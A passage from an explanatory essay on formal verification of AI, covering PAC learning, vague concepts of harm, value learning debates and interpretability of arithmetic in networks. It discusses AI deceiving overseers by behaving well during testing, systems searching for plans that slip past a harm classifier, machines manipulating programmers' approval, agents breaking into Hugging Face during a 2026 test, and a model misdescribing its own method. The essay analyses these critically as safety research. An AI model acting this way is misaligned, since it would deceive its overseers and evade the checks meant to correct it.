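People also disagree more about harm than about cats, so there may be no classifier on the list that matches every label. *PAC Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, also gives a bound for this case. With the same list and δ, about 373,000 examples are enough to keep a classifier's true error rate within one percentage point of its error rate on the examples.

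For neural networks the bound is usually useless, because there are so many possible networks. If a network has a million weights, each stored as a 64-bit number, there are 2 to the power of 64 million possible networks, and the formula requires about 4.4 billion examples. With a million examples, it guarantees only an error rate of at most 44, but no error rate can exceed 1. Zhang notes in a footnote that the bound guarantees nothing whenever a network has many more weights than examples.

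Developers can avoid this problem by testing the finished network on examples that were not used in its training. There is then only one classifier, so |*H*| is 1 and the first logarithm is zero. If the network classifies 461 of these new examples without a mistake, the developers can claim with 99% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%, however many weights it has.

All these results assume that the new cases come from the same source as the examples, an assumption IISc lists among the basic features of the theory. If a developer trains a classifier on photographs of household cats and somebody uses it on cartoons, the guarantee no longer applies, and another million such photographs would not restore it. Inputs chosen by an attacker also count as coming from a different source.

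### Many concepts fit the same examples

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed a way to build intelligent machines that love people. Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky warns that a superintelligence built this way might learn to value smiles and fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a machine of that intelligence could certainly tell such pictures from real human faces, since people do so easily.

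Yudkowsky answers that telling two things apart is easier than knowing which of them belongs in a category. He imagines a machine trained on three smiles, which people have labelled as smiles, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, which they have labelled as other things. The machine then encounters another human smile and two molecular smiley faces. It could class the molecular faces as smiles or leave them out, and either choice would be consistent with every label in the training data. The machine can tell a molecular face from a human one, but the examples do not show whether that difference matters, so the result depends on how the machine generalises, which researchers call its inductive bias.

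This bias has to rule out an enormous number of possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images. The number of ways to sort those images into two groups is 2 raised to the power of that number. A learner that treated every sorting as equally likely would have to see every possible image with its label to be sure of the concept. The PAC calculation gave a manageable figure only because somebody had already narrowed the list to 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers and assumed it included the right one. For the concept of harm, finding such a list may be most of the difficulty.

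Yudkowsky also retells a story about tanks, which he could never trace to a source and which may not be true. Researchers working for the US Army trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had kept back from training. But when the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The PAC theory allows for this outcome. A hundred fresh photographs without a mistake give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%, but only for photographs taken in the same way.

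In some cases the examples cannot contain the answer. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage, and people disagreed bitterly about whether to withdraw her life support. Yudkowsky remarks that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether withdrawing it was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labelled the pictures. Here "murder" is more like taxable income than lemons, because people had to argue about the new case before there was an answer to learn.

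The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the general task concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, describes it as extending a concept sensibly to new situations. A physicist has to decide what "mass" means after learning special relativity, and a classifier may have to decide whether some new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Physicists could use experiments to find out which notion of mass was most useful, but there is no comparable experiment for hot dogs or for the parts of morality that people have yet to settle.

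### Precise clusters with vague edges

Some alignment researchers reply that a concept can be precise even if its boundary is vague. People argue about whether an acorn or a stripped log is a tree, but trees are still a real pattern, and someone who examines a few can learn things that hold for trees in general. A child learns the word "tree" from far fewer examples than it would take to pick out one concept from all the possible ones, so the child must already group things roughly as other people do. On this view, researchers need to make the pattern precise, and they can do so while leaving it unclear whether some objects fit.

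Suppose that shrubs and young trees are equally common in a garden, that shrubs average 2 metres in height and young trees 6 metres, and that the heights in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. These numbers define both clusters exactly. A plant 5 metres tall has about a 98% probability of being a tree, and one 4 metres tall has a probability of exactly 50%. This statistical model has no cutoff height between shrubs and trees, but anyone can calculate with it, and an engineer could use it to write a specification such as "never cut down a plant that has more than a 1% chance of being a tree".

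This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that vague concepts can't be treated mathematically. It is less helpful against Yudkowsky, because somebody chose to measure height and assumed two bell curves. Other measurements or cluster shapes could put saplings with the shrubs and otherwise match the original model. For trees, the choice is somewhat constrained because a bad grouping leads to bad predictions about plants. But a bad grouping of harms may predict events just as well as a good one, and be bad only because people would object to the results. The reply therefore works best for the parts of harm that resemble lemons, such as injury and disease.

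### Understanding what people meant

Machines might also acquire suitable biases just by becoming intelligent. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argues in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that the famous disaster stories are incoherent for this reason. In one, which the psychologist Gary Marcus told in 2012, an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore finds it absurd that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable would do this while all of humanity protested. He thinks such a machine would know that its reasoning was fallible and would treat the protests as overwhelming evidence of a mistake.

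Loosemore thinks the stories seem plausible only because the people telling them picture AI as a logic engine with an explicit statement of its goal, which it takes literally and never reconsiders. He recommends a different design called swarm relaxation, in which a very large number of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, with no single constraint decisive. "Happiness" in such a system would be a huge web of associations with friendship, choice, activity and much else. A plan to drug people against their will would conflict with so many of these associations that the system could hardly settle on it. Loosemore counted about seven billion human-level intelligences of this kind, all of them people, and none of the logical kind.

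Today's language models look more like the design he favoured than the one he criticised, since their knowledge is spread over billions of weights. But many weak constraints give protection only if they do not all fail together. If the training data left out a certain kind of situation, every constraint might be unreliable there for the same reason. A concept built from weak constraints also contains no exact statement that a proof could use. Supporters of such designs accept this, but think the designs could still be more reliable than any system simple enough for a proof.

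Sotala, who had argued in 2013 for imperfect safety measures, came to agree with part of this. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* describes a programmer who tests an AI on steadily harder requests. The AI puts a red block on a green one, turns off the lights, writes a sonnet and discusses whether one of its lines would scan with a different word. Each request requires it to work out what the programmer has in mind. If it then took "make people happy" as an order to put them on dopamine drips, it would be so bad at interpreting requests that it should have failed much earlier, for instance by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

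Sotala still believed that human values are too complex to capture in a few simple rules, but by October 2015 he no longer thought this made them especially hard to learn. Researchers had found that a program trained only to judge whether English sentences were valid also formed an internal model of many regularities in the world. In *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, a workshop paper whose abstract MIRI published, he assumed that concepts such as well-being and rights cannot have an explicit formal definition. He then reviewed evidence that the brain forms its concepts with a fairly small set of mechanisms. If so, a machine built to use similar mechanisms might form similar concepts.

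Events have mostly supported Loosemore and Sotala on the question of understanding. Language models routinely work out what people mean by loosely worded requests without being given definitions. They still depend on how somebody describes a situation, as one informal test from 2026 shows. In an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. The tester gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a disguised version in which a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener then seizes the chicken, called only "one of his fellows", by the neck and argues that this fellow, who is small, pale and a bit stupid, is not really human. Claude recognised the resemblance to the story about Plato, but it took the fellow to be a person, defended his humanity and advised the listener to find a plucked bird.

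A single prompt is very weak evidence, and this one was a trick that might well have fooled a human reader too. But it does illustrate a problem for any system that has to recognise harm from a written account, because the writer can leave out the features that would have settled the matter.

### Knowing a concept and acting on it

The first readers to comment on Loosemore's essay raised a different objection. Suppose the programmers write a formula for benevolence, called B001, and build a machine to maximise it. The machine may come to understand exactly how B001 differs from what the programmers meant by benevolence and still maximise B001, just as an accountant can understand the purpose of a tax law and still look for a loophole. The difference would be one more fact about the programmers, and nothing in the machine would make it maximise what they meant instead.

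Yudkowsky adds that a correct concept can still be the wrong goal. Even if a machine's concept of a smile matched Hibbard's in every case, a powerful machine built to produce smiles might fix people's faces into permanent smiles. While the machine was still weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to be working well.

Loosemore replied that designers could include code that checks every plan with the programmers before the machine acts. Yudkowsky had suggested elsewhere that a machine meant to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore objected that a machine required to ask permission first would have to ask before doing the rewiring. He thought the disaster would follow only if the designers put efficiency above everything else, and he saw no need for them to do that.

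This is a fair answer as long as designers can write the order of priorities into the machine. They cannot do this with a trained network, because nobody writes its goals. Training shapes the network's knowledge of what people mean and its tendency to act on that knowledge at the same time, and good performance on the training examples does not show that the two are connected in the way the developers want. The objection about caring therefore still stands, but in a different form from the one Loosemore's readers gave it. The danger is that a trained network picks up a goal close to but different from the intended one, rather than that it follows a badly written formula to the letter.

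In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into another company's computers is a clear case of harm, so a vague definition was probably not the problem. But the break-in alone does not show whether the agents mistook the intrusion for part of the exercise or recognised it as forbidden and went ahead. The distinction matters in practice because better examples might correct a mistake of recognition but would do much less for a system that already recognised the intrusion as forbidden.

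Sotala eventually settled on a weaker claim than his earlier one, that human values are harder to learn and adopt correctly than most other concepts. One of his reasons was that a machine might learn human values well and then develop them differently. In an example he took from a commenter on Goertzel's blog, people's concern for animals seems to be growing slowly, held back by their enjoyment of meat. A machine that started with the same values but had no digestive system might come much sooner to count a cow's life as equal to a person's. Most of the people who trained the machine would not have expected this, whether or not it was a moral improvement.

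### Recognising a trustworthy machine

The other conclusion, that people could recognise a trustworthy AI system without defining trustworthiness, is harder to support. People judge one another fairly well, but they have practised on other humans all their lives, with plenty of chances to find out when they were wrong. AI systems are produced differently, so the tone of voice or readiness to admit a mistake that suggests honesty in a person may mean nothing in a system that learned to imitate human writing.

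People might try to learn the signs of trustworthiness from AI systems alone. Even if they considered only about a million possible rules for telling trustworthy systems from the rest, and accepted a 5% error rate and a 5% chance that an unlucky sample would lead them to a worse rule, the PAC formula suggests they would need roughly 340 examples of advanced systems. Each example would have to be drawn independently from the same source and have a settled verdict on whether the system deserved trust. No such collection exists. Each generation of systems also differs from the last, so the older examples would come from a different source.

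Judgement can fail even among people. Sotala spoke with someone who scored very high on measures of psychopathy and reported having no emotional empathy. Until quite late in life, this person had believed that people cried and showed other signs of distress as a conscious strategy to win sympathy. They found out otherwise only when a partner was crying in their arms. They said they had been socially successful and even charismatic all along. The case rests on one person's report, but it shows how someone can behave in the expected way while understanding the purpose of that behaviour very differently.

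A machine might have a motive to keep up such an appearance. One that had acquired the wrong values, and knew its makers would change them if they found out, would do best to behave well during testing. Sotala also suspects that many people behave decently partly because others hold them to account, and he cites the saying that power corrupts. If he is right, the good behaviour of people or machines under supervision is limited evidence of how they would behave without it.

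Goertzel was more hopeful. He proposed that if people teach a system human values consistently and thoroughly while its intelligence rises to the human level, it will very likely end up with those values. His condition was that the system should have little computing power beyond what it needs to fulfil its teachers' requests, presumably so that it has little to spare for other purposes. The proposal is plausible for a system that develops slowly under close observation, but it doesn't address what happens above the human level, where the teachers can no longer follow everything the system does.

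### What provers check instead

Formal verification needs a formula, and nobody can write one that covers all pedestrians and nothing else, or all harmful actions and nothing else. Engineers who want a proof therefore have to substitute a definition they can state formally. The proof then applies to that substitute, so how much the proof is worth depends on how well the substitute matches the original concept.

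One substitute for a definition is a physical measurement. McCarthy observes that a theory of an approximate concept often includes sufficient conditions and necessary conditions, but none that are both. For example, a block may rest partly on another, so that it is neither clearly on it nor clearly off it. A theory can give one condition under which the block is definitely on and another under which it is definitely off, and leave the cases in between undecided. Safety engineers can do something similar by setting a stricter requirement than the concept would. If a car provably stops for any solid object more than 30 centimetres tall in its path, it will stop for almost every pedestrian without anyone having to define "pedestrian". It will also stop for cardboard boxes, and it may run over a child lying in the road.

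Harm is hard to replace with a single measurement. Engineers can prove that a robot arm never presses on anything with more than a certain force, which rules out crushing someone's hand, but the arm could still block a fire exit. Someone has to think of each further harm and find a way to measure it before engineers can prove that the arm won't cause it.

Another approach uses labelled examples directly. A prover can check that a network's answer stays the same under slight changes to a photograph that people have labelled as showing a pedestrian. This property, called robustness, covers only images very close to the chosen photographs.

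The most ambitious substitute is the learned concept itself. Developers could train a classifier *C* to label actions as harmful or harmless, then treat its verdict as the specification. With *f*(*x*) again standing for the system's action and *A* for the assumptions, the property to prove would be

$$\forall x:\; A(x) \Rightarrow C(x, f(x)) = \text{harmless}.$$

This is an exact mathematical statement, since *C* is a fixed calculation, and it needs no definition of harm in words. A gatekeeper program could make the statement true fairly easily by blocking every action *C* classifies as harmful, provided the program always has a harmless action to fall back on. The guarantee would be exactly as reliable as *C* is at identifying harm.

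But a classifier that performs well in tests may perform much worse once a system starts choosing actions to get past it. Suppose a system considers 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, and *C* catches 99% of the harmful ones while passing all the others. That leaves 10 harmful plans among the 9,010 that pass. If the system picked one of the plans that pass at random, it would choose a harmful one about once in 900 attempts. If it instead picks the most effective plan that passes, and the harmful plans are the most effective, it will choose a harmful one every time. The proof remains valid in both cases, but *C* was tested on plans from a different source than the system's own search.

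McCarthy gives a simple example of the same gap between a formal concept and the thing it stands for. A robot plans with a theory in which one block is either on another or not, and a proof in that theory shows that a sequence of moves will build a tower. Real blocks can be off-centre, so the proof is useful only if describing the blocks in the theory's terms and working out the result of a move there gives the same answer as making the move and then describing the result. McCarthy writes this requirement as an equation, but only between the robot's theory and a slightly more detailed theory of blocks. Someone has to watch the robot stack real blocks to learn whether the requirement also holds for them.

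## Why capable systems rely on regularities that can only be described roughly

An image classifier that labels chairs correctly must be responding to something chairs have in common, even if nobody can state what it is. Some researchers think most useful knowledge is like this. They argue that the world contains many approximate regularities, meaning patterns that hold usually or roughly and have no known short, exact statement, and that a system that exploits these patterns will outperform one that does not. They conclude that a very capable AI system's behaviour will be as inexact as the patterns it relies on, so nobody will find a short, exact theory that predicts it.

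The evidence for the first two steps is good. The third is true of only some systems. The fourth may well be true of the most capable systems, but it rules out a kind of theory that a formal guarantee does not always need.

### Patterns worth using

*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) gives a simple example of an approximate regularity. Among people who take the SAT, an American university entrance test, verbal and maths scores have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that either score determined the other exactly. Knowing a student's verbal score therefore helps predict the maths score, but the typical error is still √(1 − 0.72²), or about 69%, of what it would be without the verbal score. The pattern is real and useful, though nobody expects to find an equation that removes the remaining error.

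Leslie Valiant, who devised the PAC theory of learning, calls knowledge "theoryful" if a good predictive theory covers it and "theoryless" if none does. Predicting a planet's orbit from Newton's laws is theoryful. In *Probably Approximately Correct*, Valiant (2013) points out that no equation guarantees success in a job interview or choosing a partner. He also notes that most people manage their money adequately in an economy they do not fully understand. He thinks most human behaviour is theoryless but often highly effective.

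Valiant adds that the distinction depends on who is predicting. Gravity is theoryful to a physicist but not to a bird, which must still deal with it to fly. This weakens the first step a little, because a pattern that has no exact statement today may get one later. People threw spears accurately for thousands of years before anyone could write an equation for a spear's path.

The main evidence for the second step comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviews seventy years of AI research. In Sutton's account, researchers repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, only to lose to general methods that used more computing power. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, some teams programmed in what they knew about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They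 lost to statistical methods that used much less of this knowledge and much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes, but deep neural networks have since replaced them.

Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wants researchers to stop looking for simple descriptions of space, objects or other agents, and to build in only methods that let a machine find good approximations for itself.

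Sutton's cases do not all support the second step equally well. He counts Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as one of them, because the program relied on massive search where its rivals relied on human understanding of chess. But a programmer can state exactly how to search through sequences of moves, so the success of a general method is not always evidence for inexact patterns. Sutton also mentions that modern vision networks still have convolution built in, so they apply the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. Convolution relies on a short, exact statement about images (an object can appear anywhere in a picture), and building it in proved useful. The economist Brad DeLong, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), grants that Sutton's insight "keeps winning" but asks where it stops applying.

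Speech and vision are better evidence, and in vision some of the useful patterns are ones that people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes and altered each one very slightly, until an existing classifier gave it a wrong label that they had picked at random. They then recorded the wrong label as if it were correct. To a person, the collection now contained ordinary pictures of dogs labelled as cats or ships. But a new network trained on it labelled about 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, where guessing would have achieved 10%. The alterations must have carried information about the classes that no person could see.

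In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible dog would lead to wrong answers. It still reached about 44% accuracy.

Later work narrowed this finding. Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed adversarial inputs whose alterations carried no such information, so some adversarial inputs only expose errors in the network. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported that the hidden patterns were of little use to networks trained without labels, which suggests that the patterns may depend as much on the training method as on the world. Still, an attacker can exploit the same patterns that make an ordinary image classifier more accurate on ordinary photographs.

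### How networks add numbers

Arithmetic is a good test of the third step because the exact rule for adding two numbers is known, so any inexactness in a network's addition must come from the network.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open language models as they completed short calculations such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity from a different calculation, and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. In Llama 3 8B, the model they describe most fully, a set of components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on calculations it got right. In each of the later layers, only about 200 neurons (1.5%) mattered much.

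The researchers could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation to simple rules. One neuron became active in subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range slightly more likely. Others responded to features such as the first number being even. The model answers 158 when many of these rules each make that answer slightly more likely and together make it the most likely. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and regard it as something between memorising sums and knowing how to do them.

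They also checked that the rules caused the answers. Switching off all the neurons that followed one rule reduced accuracy on the calculations it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and did less damage to other calculations. In another model, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The model's mistakes are the most interesting part for anyone hoping to predict it. The researchers first suspected that it failed when too few rules applied. In fact, the calculations it got wrong had *more* relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. Even with the rules listed, then, there is no short description of which calculations will fail. This supports the third step. (The researchers chose the types of rule themselves, and they warn that people may impose their own categories on a network.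 The models also treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, so they cannot work digit by digit as a child does.)

Anthropic's researchers found something similar in 2025 when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model with more readable parts trained to imitate them, and follows the calculation through the replacements. One path roughly estimated the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. Another found the exact last digit, using a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, the paths gave 95.

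When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from human writing and had learned to do addition separately. The model also used the same table entry in text that contained no sums. In a list of academic references, the entry helped it predict that volume 36 of a journal would date from 1995, apparently because the first volume would have appeared in 1960. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. Anthropic built the model, but its *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that strategies like these "arrive inscrutable to us".

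The two-path method can give an exact sum even though one path only estimates it. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if the rough total is always less than 5 away from the true one, only one number ending in 5 can fit. With a rough total of 92, 95 fits because it is 3 away, and 85 does not because it is 7 away. If someone proved that the rough total is always less than 5 off, that the last digit is always right, and that the model always combines the two in this way, they would have proved that the model always adds correctly. Nobody has proved any of this about Claude, but the example shows that a system can contain inexact parts and still behave exactly, a possibility the third step leaves out.

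Some small networks do learn an exact method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add whole numbers, starting again from 0 after 112, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised these and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the pairs right.

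By studying the weights, the researchers worked out how. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives every possible answer *c* a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k \in \{14,\,35,\,41,\,42,\,52\}} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where *a* and *b* are the numbers to be added and each α is a fixed positive weight. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1, so its score is the highest. A single cosine would be a poor guide. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one, and a little noise could reverse them. If all five count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 against 5.

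This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others, so what the formula left out was mostly noise.

It is unclear how far this success extends. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a network of a different design. But *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the method is specific to this kind of addition, and *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) says exact analysis is likely to be hard even for other operations on the same clock, since some have no neat formula to look for. Networks can also learn different methods for the same task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*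 (2024), researchers have found networks that add by a method nicknamed "pizza" rather than the "clock" method that Nanda and colleagues found, and one network can use several methods in parallel.

Developers might be able to build on the cases that do work. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a network to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out how it did so. They then copied that network into a larger one, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network was also accurate, and it used the copied part for both addition and subtraction.

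So the third step describes general-purpose language models better than small networks trained on one exact task, roughly as one would expect. Training a network only on clock addition, with a penalty on large weights, favours the one rule that covers every case. In a language model's training data, sums are scattered among everything else that people write, and a collection of partial rules gets most of them right.

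### Momentum and fitness

In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that there is a simple theory of intelligence in general, which could exist even if every capable system is messy inside. He thinks intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its traits, because the answer depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

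Ngo used the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that rationality is like momentum, something a precise theory can describe. He suggested that people who hold this view find it natural to think that there is one ideal theory of decision-making, or that contradictory preferences are very bad for an agent even when they do no obvious harm. He used the phrase to explain his scepticism about agent foundations, the search for a mathematical theory of agents that was MIRI's speciality. He offered this scepticism as an intuition rather than a full argument. His main evidence was that human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest imitation of it.

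Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, disagreed even about the biology. She replied that fitness has a good definition, the expected number of an organism's descendants, and that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. Physics can explain which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely, even though no simple equation describes the coastline of Africa. In the same way, a theory of intelligence could describe what minds in general can do, even though each particular mind is messy.

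Ngo accepted that an abstract theory of evolution is possible, but doubted that it would be very useful. It might predict that a species will evolve faster when predators are present, which does not help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy answered that people who build new things need theory. Engineers who worked only by trial and error would struggle to make a car that never explodes, because the explosions might be too rare to show up in a practical number of tests. Cryptographers worked almost without theory for most of history, but now depend on it.

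PAC learning supports both views. It is an exact theory that covers classifiers nobody can describe, as Kosoy would expect. Valiant combines the two views. He thinks most knowledge is theoryless, but that computer science can explain how organisms and machines acquire it. However, PAC learning provides very little information about a particular system, and its simplest bound usually guarantees nothing about a neural network. A theory of intelligence could be true and elegant but just as uninformative about the system someone wants to deploy.

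Another participant gave the example of multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers). The school method takes about *n*³ steps for tables with *n* rows. A more complicated method takes about *n*^2.8, and those that get near *n*^2.4 are far more complicated than that. If algorithms for intelligence follow the same pattern, people may be unable to understand the best ones. Kosoy thought it likely that mathematicians could eventually develop a theory of the subject, by proving either that a best method exists and is simple enough to understand, or that the improvements keep getting more complicated forever.

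The example offers more hope for guarantees than the participant intended. Mathematicians have proved that the complicated methods give the right product for every pair of tables, which was possible because "the right product" has an exact definition and they designed the methods with a proof in mind. A training run also produces a complicated algorithm, but without a proof, and often nobody has defined exactly what it should compute.

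### Certainty and learning

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks guarantees and capability conflict in principle. In his talk *Certainty or Intelligence* (2024), he described this conflict as a dilemma. People want proof that an autonomous system can only behave safely, but they also want it to adapt to circumstances it has never encountered, and he considers these goals incompatible. *Certainty vs. Intelligence* (2024), a paper, sets out his reasons.

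In October 2023, a collision in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, but the pedestrian ended up underneath it. The taxi then moved out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Let *A* be the event that someone is under the car and *B* the event that its sensors report hitting a pedestrian. By Bayes' rule, the probability the car should give to *A* after the report is

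$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Suppose the car initially gives *A*, the event that someone is under it, a probability of one in a million, and its sensors report a hit 99% of the time when someone is there and once in 100,000 times when nobody is. After a report, the probability of *A* rises to about 9%, which is high enough that the car should stay still. But if the car starts out certain that nobody can be under it, then *P*(*A*) = 0, and the probability stays at zero whatever the sensors report. A starting probability of 1 cannot change either. Lee concludes that certainty makes learning impossible, and that without learning there is no intelligence.

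The mathematics is correct, but it concerns the car's certainty about its surroundings, whereas a formal guarantee gives engineers certainty about the car, provided that the assumptions hold. They might prove that after any reported collision the car stays where it is until a person has looked underneath. That rule would have prevented the dragging without requiring the car to be certain of anything, so the car could keep revising its probability for *A* as evidence came in.

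Engineers could prove that a program using Bayes' rule never becomes certain of a claim. If the claim's probability starts between 0 and 1, the rule keeps it there as long as the evidence was possible whether the claim was true or false. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the proof would also have to show that rounding never turns a tiny probability into zero.

Lee's example supports a better argument than the one he draws from it. He imagines that the car assigns zero probability to a pedestrian being underneath it because of a proof that no pedestrian could fit there. If engineers relied on such a proof and programmed the car to ignore the possibility, no evidence could correct the car's belief if the proof rested on a mistaken assumption about the world. This is a good reason not to build a proof's assumptions into a system as certainties, but engineers can avoid doing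 that and still use proofs.

He also points out that a system that learns in use keeps changing, so a proof about its weights one day may not apply the next. This is a serious difficulty for proofs about the part that learns, but a fixed part around it can still enforce a limit. For example, a chess program's judgement can keep improving while a fixed routine restricts it to legal moves.

Lee's second argument is more speculative. He suggests that prediction is the foundation of intelligence, and that logic, mathematics and algorithms are products of intelligence. Even a worm with 302 neurons predicts the sensations its own movements will cause. Language models learn to predict text, and they make the sort of arithmetic errors a student makes, although they run on chips that calculate almost flawlessly. Lee therefore doubts that anyone will explain their behaviour as a series of logical steps.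 He compares the attempt to explaining Russia's war in Ukraine by the laws of physics. Telling somebody that a bank refused their loan because a trillion calculations produced a number below one does not usefully explain the decision.

This seems right about explanations that people can follow. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Edward A. Lee* (Lee and Steffen, 2025), Lee calls something explainable only if people can understand the sequence of deductions that leads to it. He accepts that a machine-checked proof does not have to meet that standard, but he objects that automated provers can handle only very small networks, and he thinks it almost delusional to expect them to catch up. This forecast about tools could be correct even if certainty and intelligence are compatible in principle.

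By Lee's own definition in the same interview, to trust someone or something is to be willing to let it take actions that could cause harm, with confidence that they will not. This definition does not mention proof, so people could trust a system that nobody had proved safe if they had another good reason for confidence.

### Rough with a bound, and merely rough

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, distinguishes on his website Meaningness between approximations with a known range and error bound and those without. The argument for relying on approximate regularities is strong for the first kind. In the simplest model of an amplifier, for example, the output voltage is a constant times the input voltage, plus another constant. No real amplifier follows this exactly, but engineers can rely on the model because they know the range of inputs over which it nearly holds and can measure the largest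 error within that range. Beyond that range, the sound distorts, and eventually parts melt.

Most knowledge has neither a numerical margin of error nor a complete list of the conditions under which it holds. A stretch of DNA may be definitely a gene, definitely not one, or a sort of gene, but it is never a gene to within 3%. Statements about genes hold under conditions that biologists cannot list in full and may not know about. Chapman calls these "usualness conditions". Even computer chips depend on such conditions, since a cosmic ray occasionally changes a bit in memory.

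An approximation with an error bound can support a proof about a system that is far too complicated to describe. Let *f* be the complicated system and *g* a simple formula that approximates it. If the error is never more than ε on inputs that satisfy the assumptions *A*, and *g* always stays at least ε below some limit *L*, then *f* respects the limit too:

$$\forall x:\; A(x) \Rightarrow |f(x)-g(x)| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; g(x) \le L-\varepsilon \quad\text{implies}\quad \forall x:\; A(x) \Rightarrow f(x) \le L.$$

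If a simple formula always matches a network's setting for a water heater to within 2 degrees, and the formula never gives more than 58, then the network never sets the heater above 60. We can establish this limit without knowing why the network chooses 51 on one day and 53 on the next.

The bound has to cover the worst case. The cosine formula for clock addition explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, but that is an average, and by itself it doesn't rule out a large error on a particular pair of numbers. The argument from approximate regularities is strong for most of what a language model has learned, because nobody knows how to measure the error. For example, there is no unit for how far off a model's idea of harm is, and the conditions under which that idea works are largely unknown.

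The argument has less force where someone can state the property exactly. If it succeeds, it shows that nobody will have a short theory of what the system does, but a guarantee doesn't have to be short or a theory. Suppose someone wants to know whether Llama 3 8B correctly adds every pair of whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000. With the wording fixed and any randomness switched off, they can test all 501,501 pairs. If every answer is right, the list of results proves the property for that model running in that way, without anyone having to understand the bag of heuristics behind the answers. The model does make mistakes in arithmetic, so the list might instead show exactly where it fails.

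A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 words, far too many to check one by one, so a guarantee about free text requires a proof that covers huge numbers of inputs at once. Such a proof is easy when the limit comes from a part that people wrote, such as a cut-off on the voltage a controller can send to a motor. It is much harder when the property depends on learned weights, because the proof then has to follow the calculation through them, and provers can only handle networks up to a certain size.

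## Proving properties of a trained neural network

To prove something about a trained network, people give a program called a prover the network's weights, a region of inputs, and a property that the output should have for every input in the region. The prover may prove the property, or refute it by finding a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output lacks the property. It may also run out of time without showing whether the property holds. Such undecided cases become common as networks and regions grow.

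### Bounds from simple arithmetic

A network with two inputs, two neurons and one output is small enough to check by hand. Let

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2+0.5.$$

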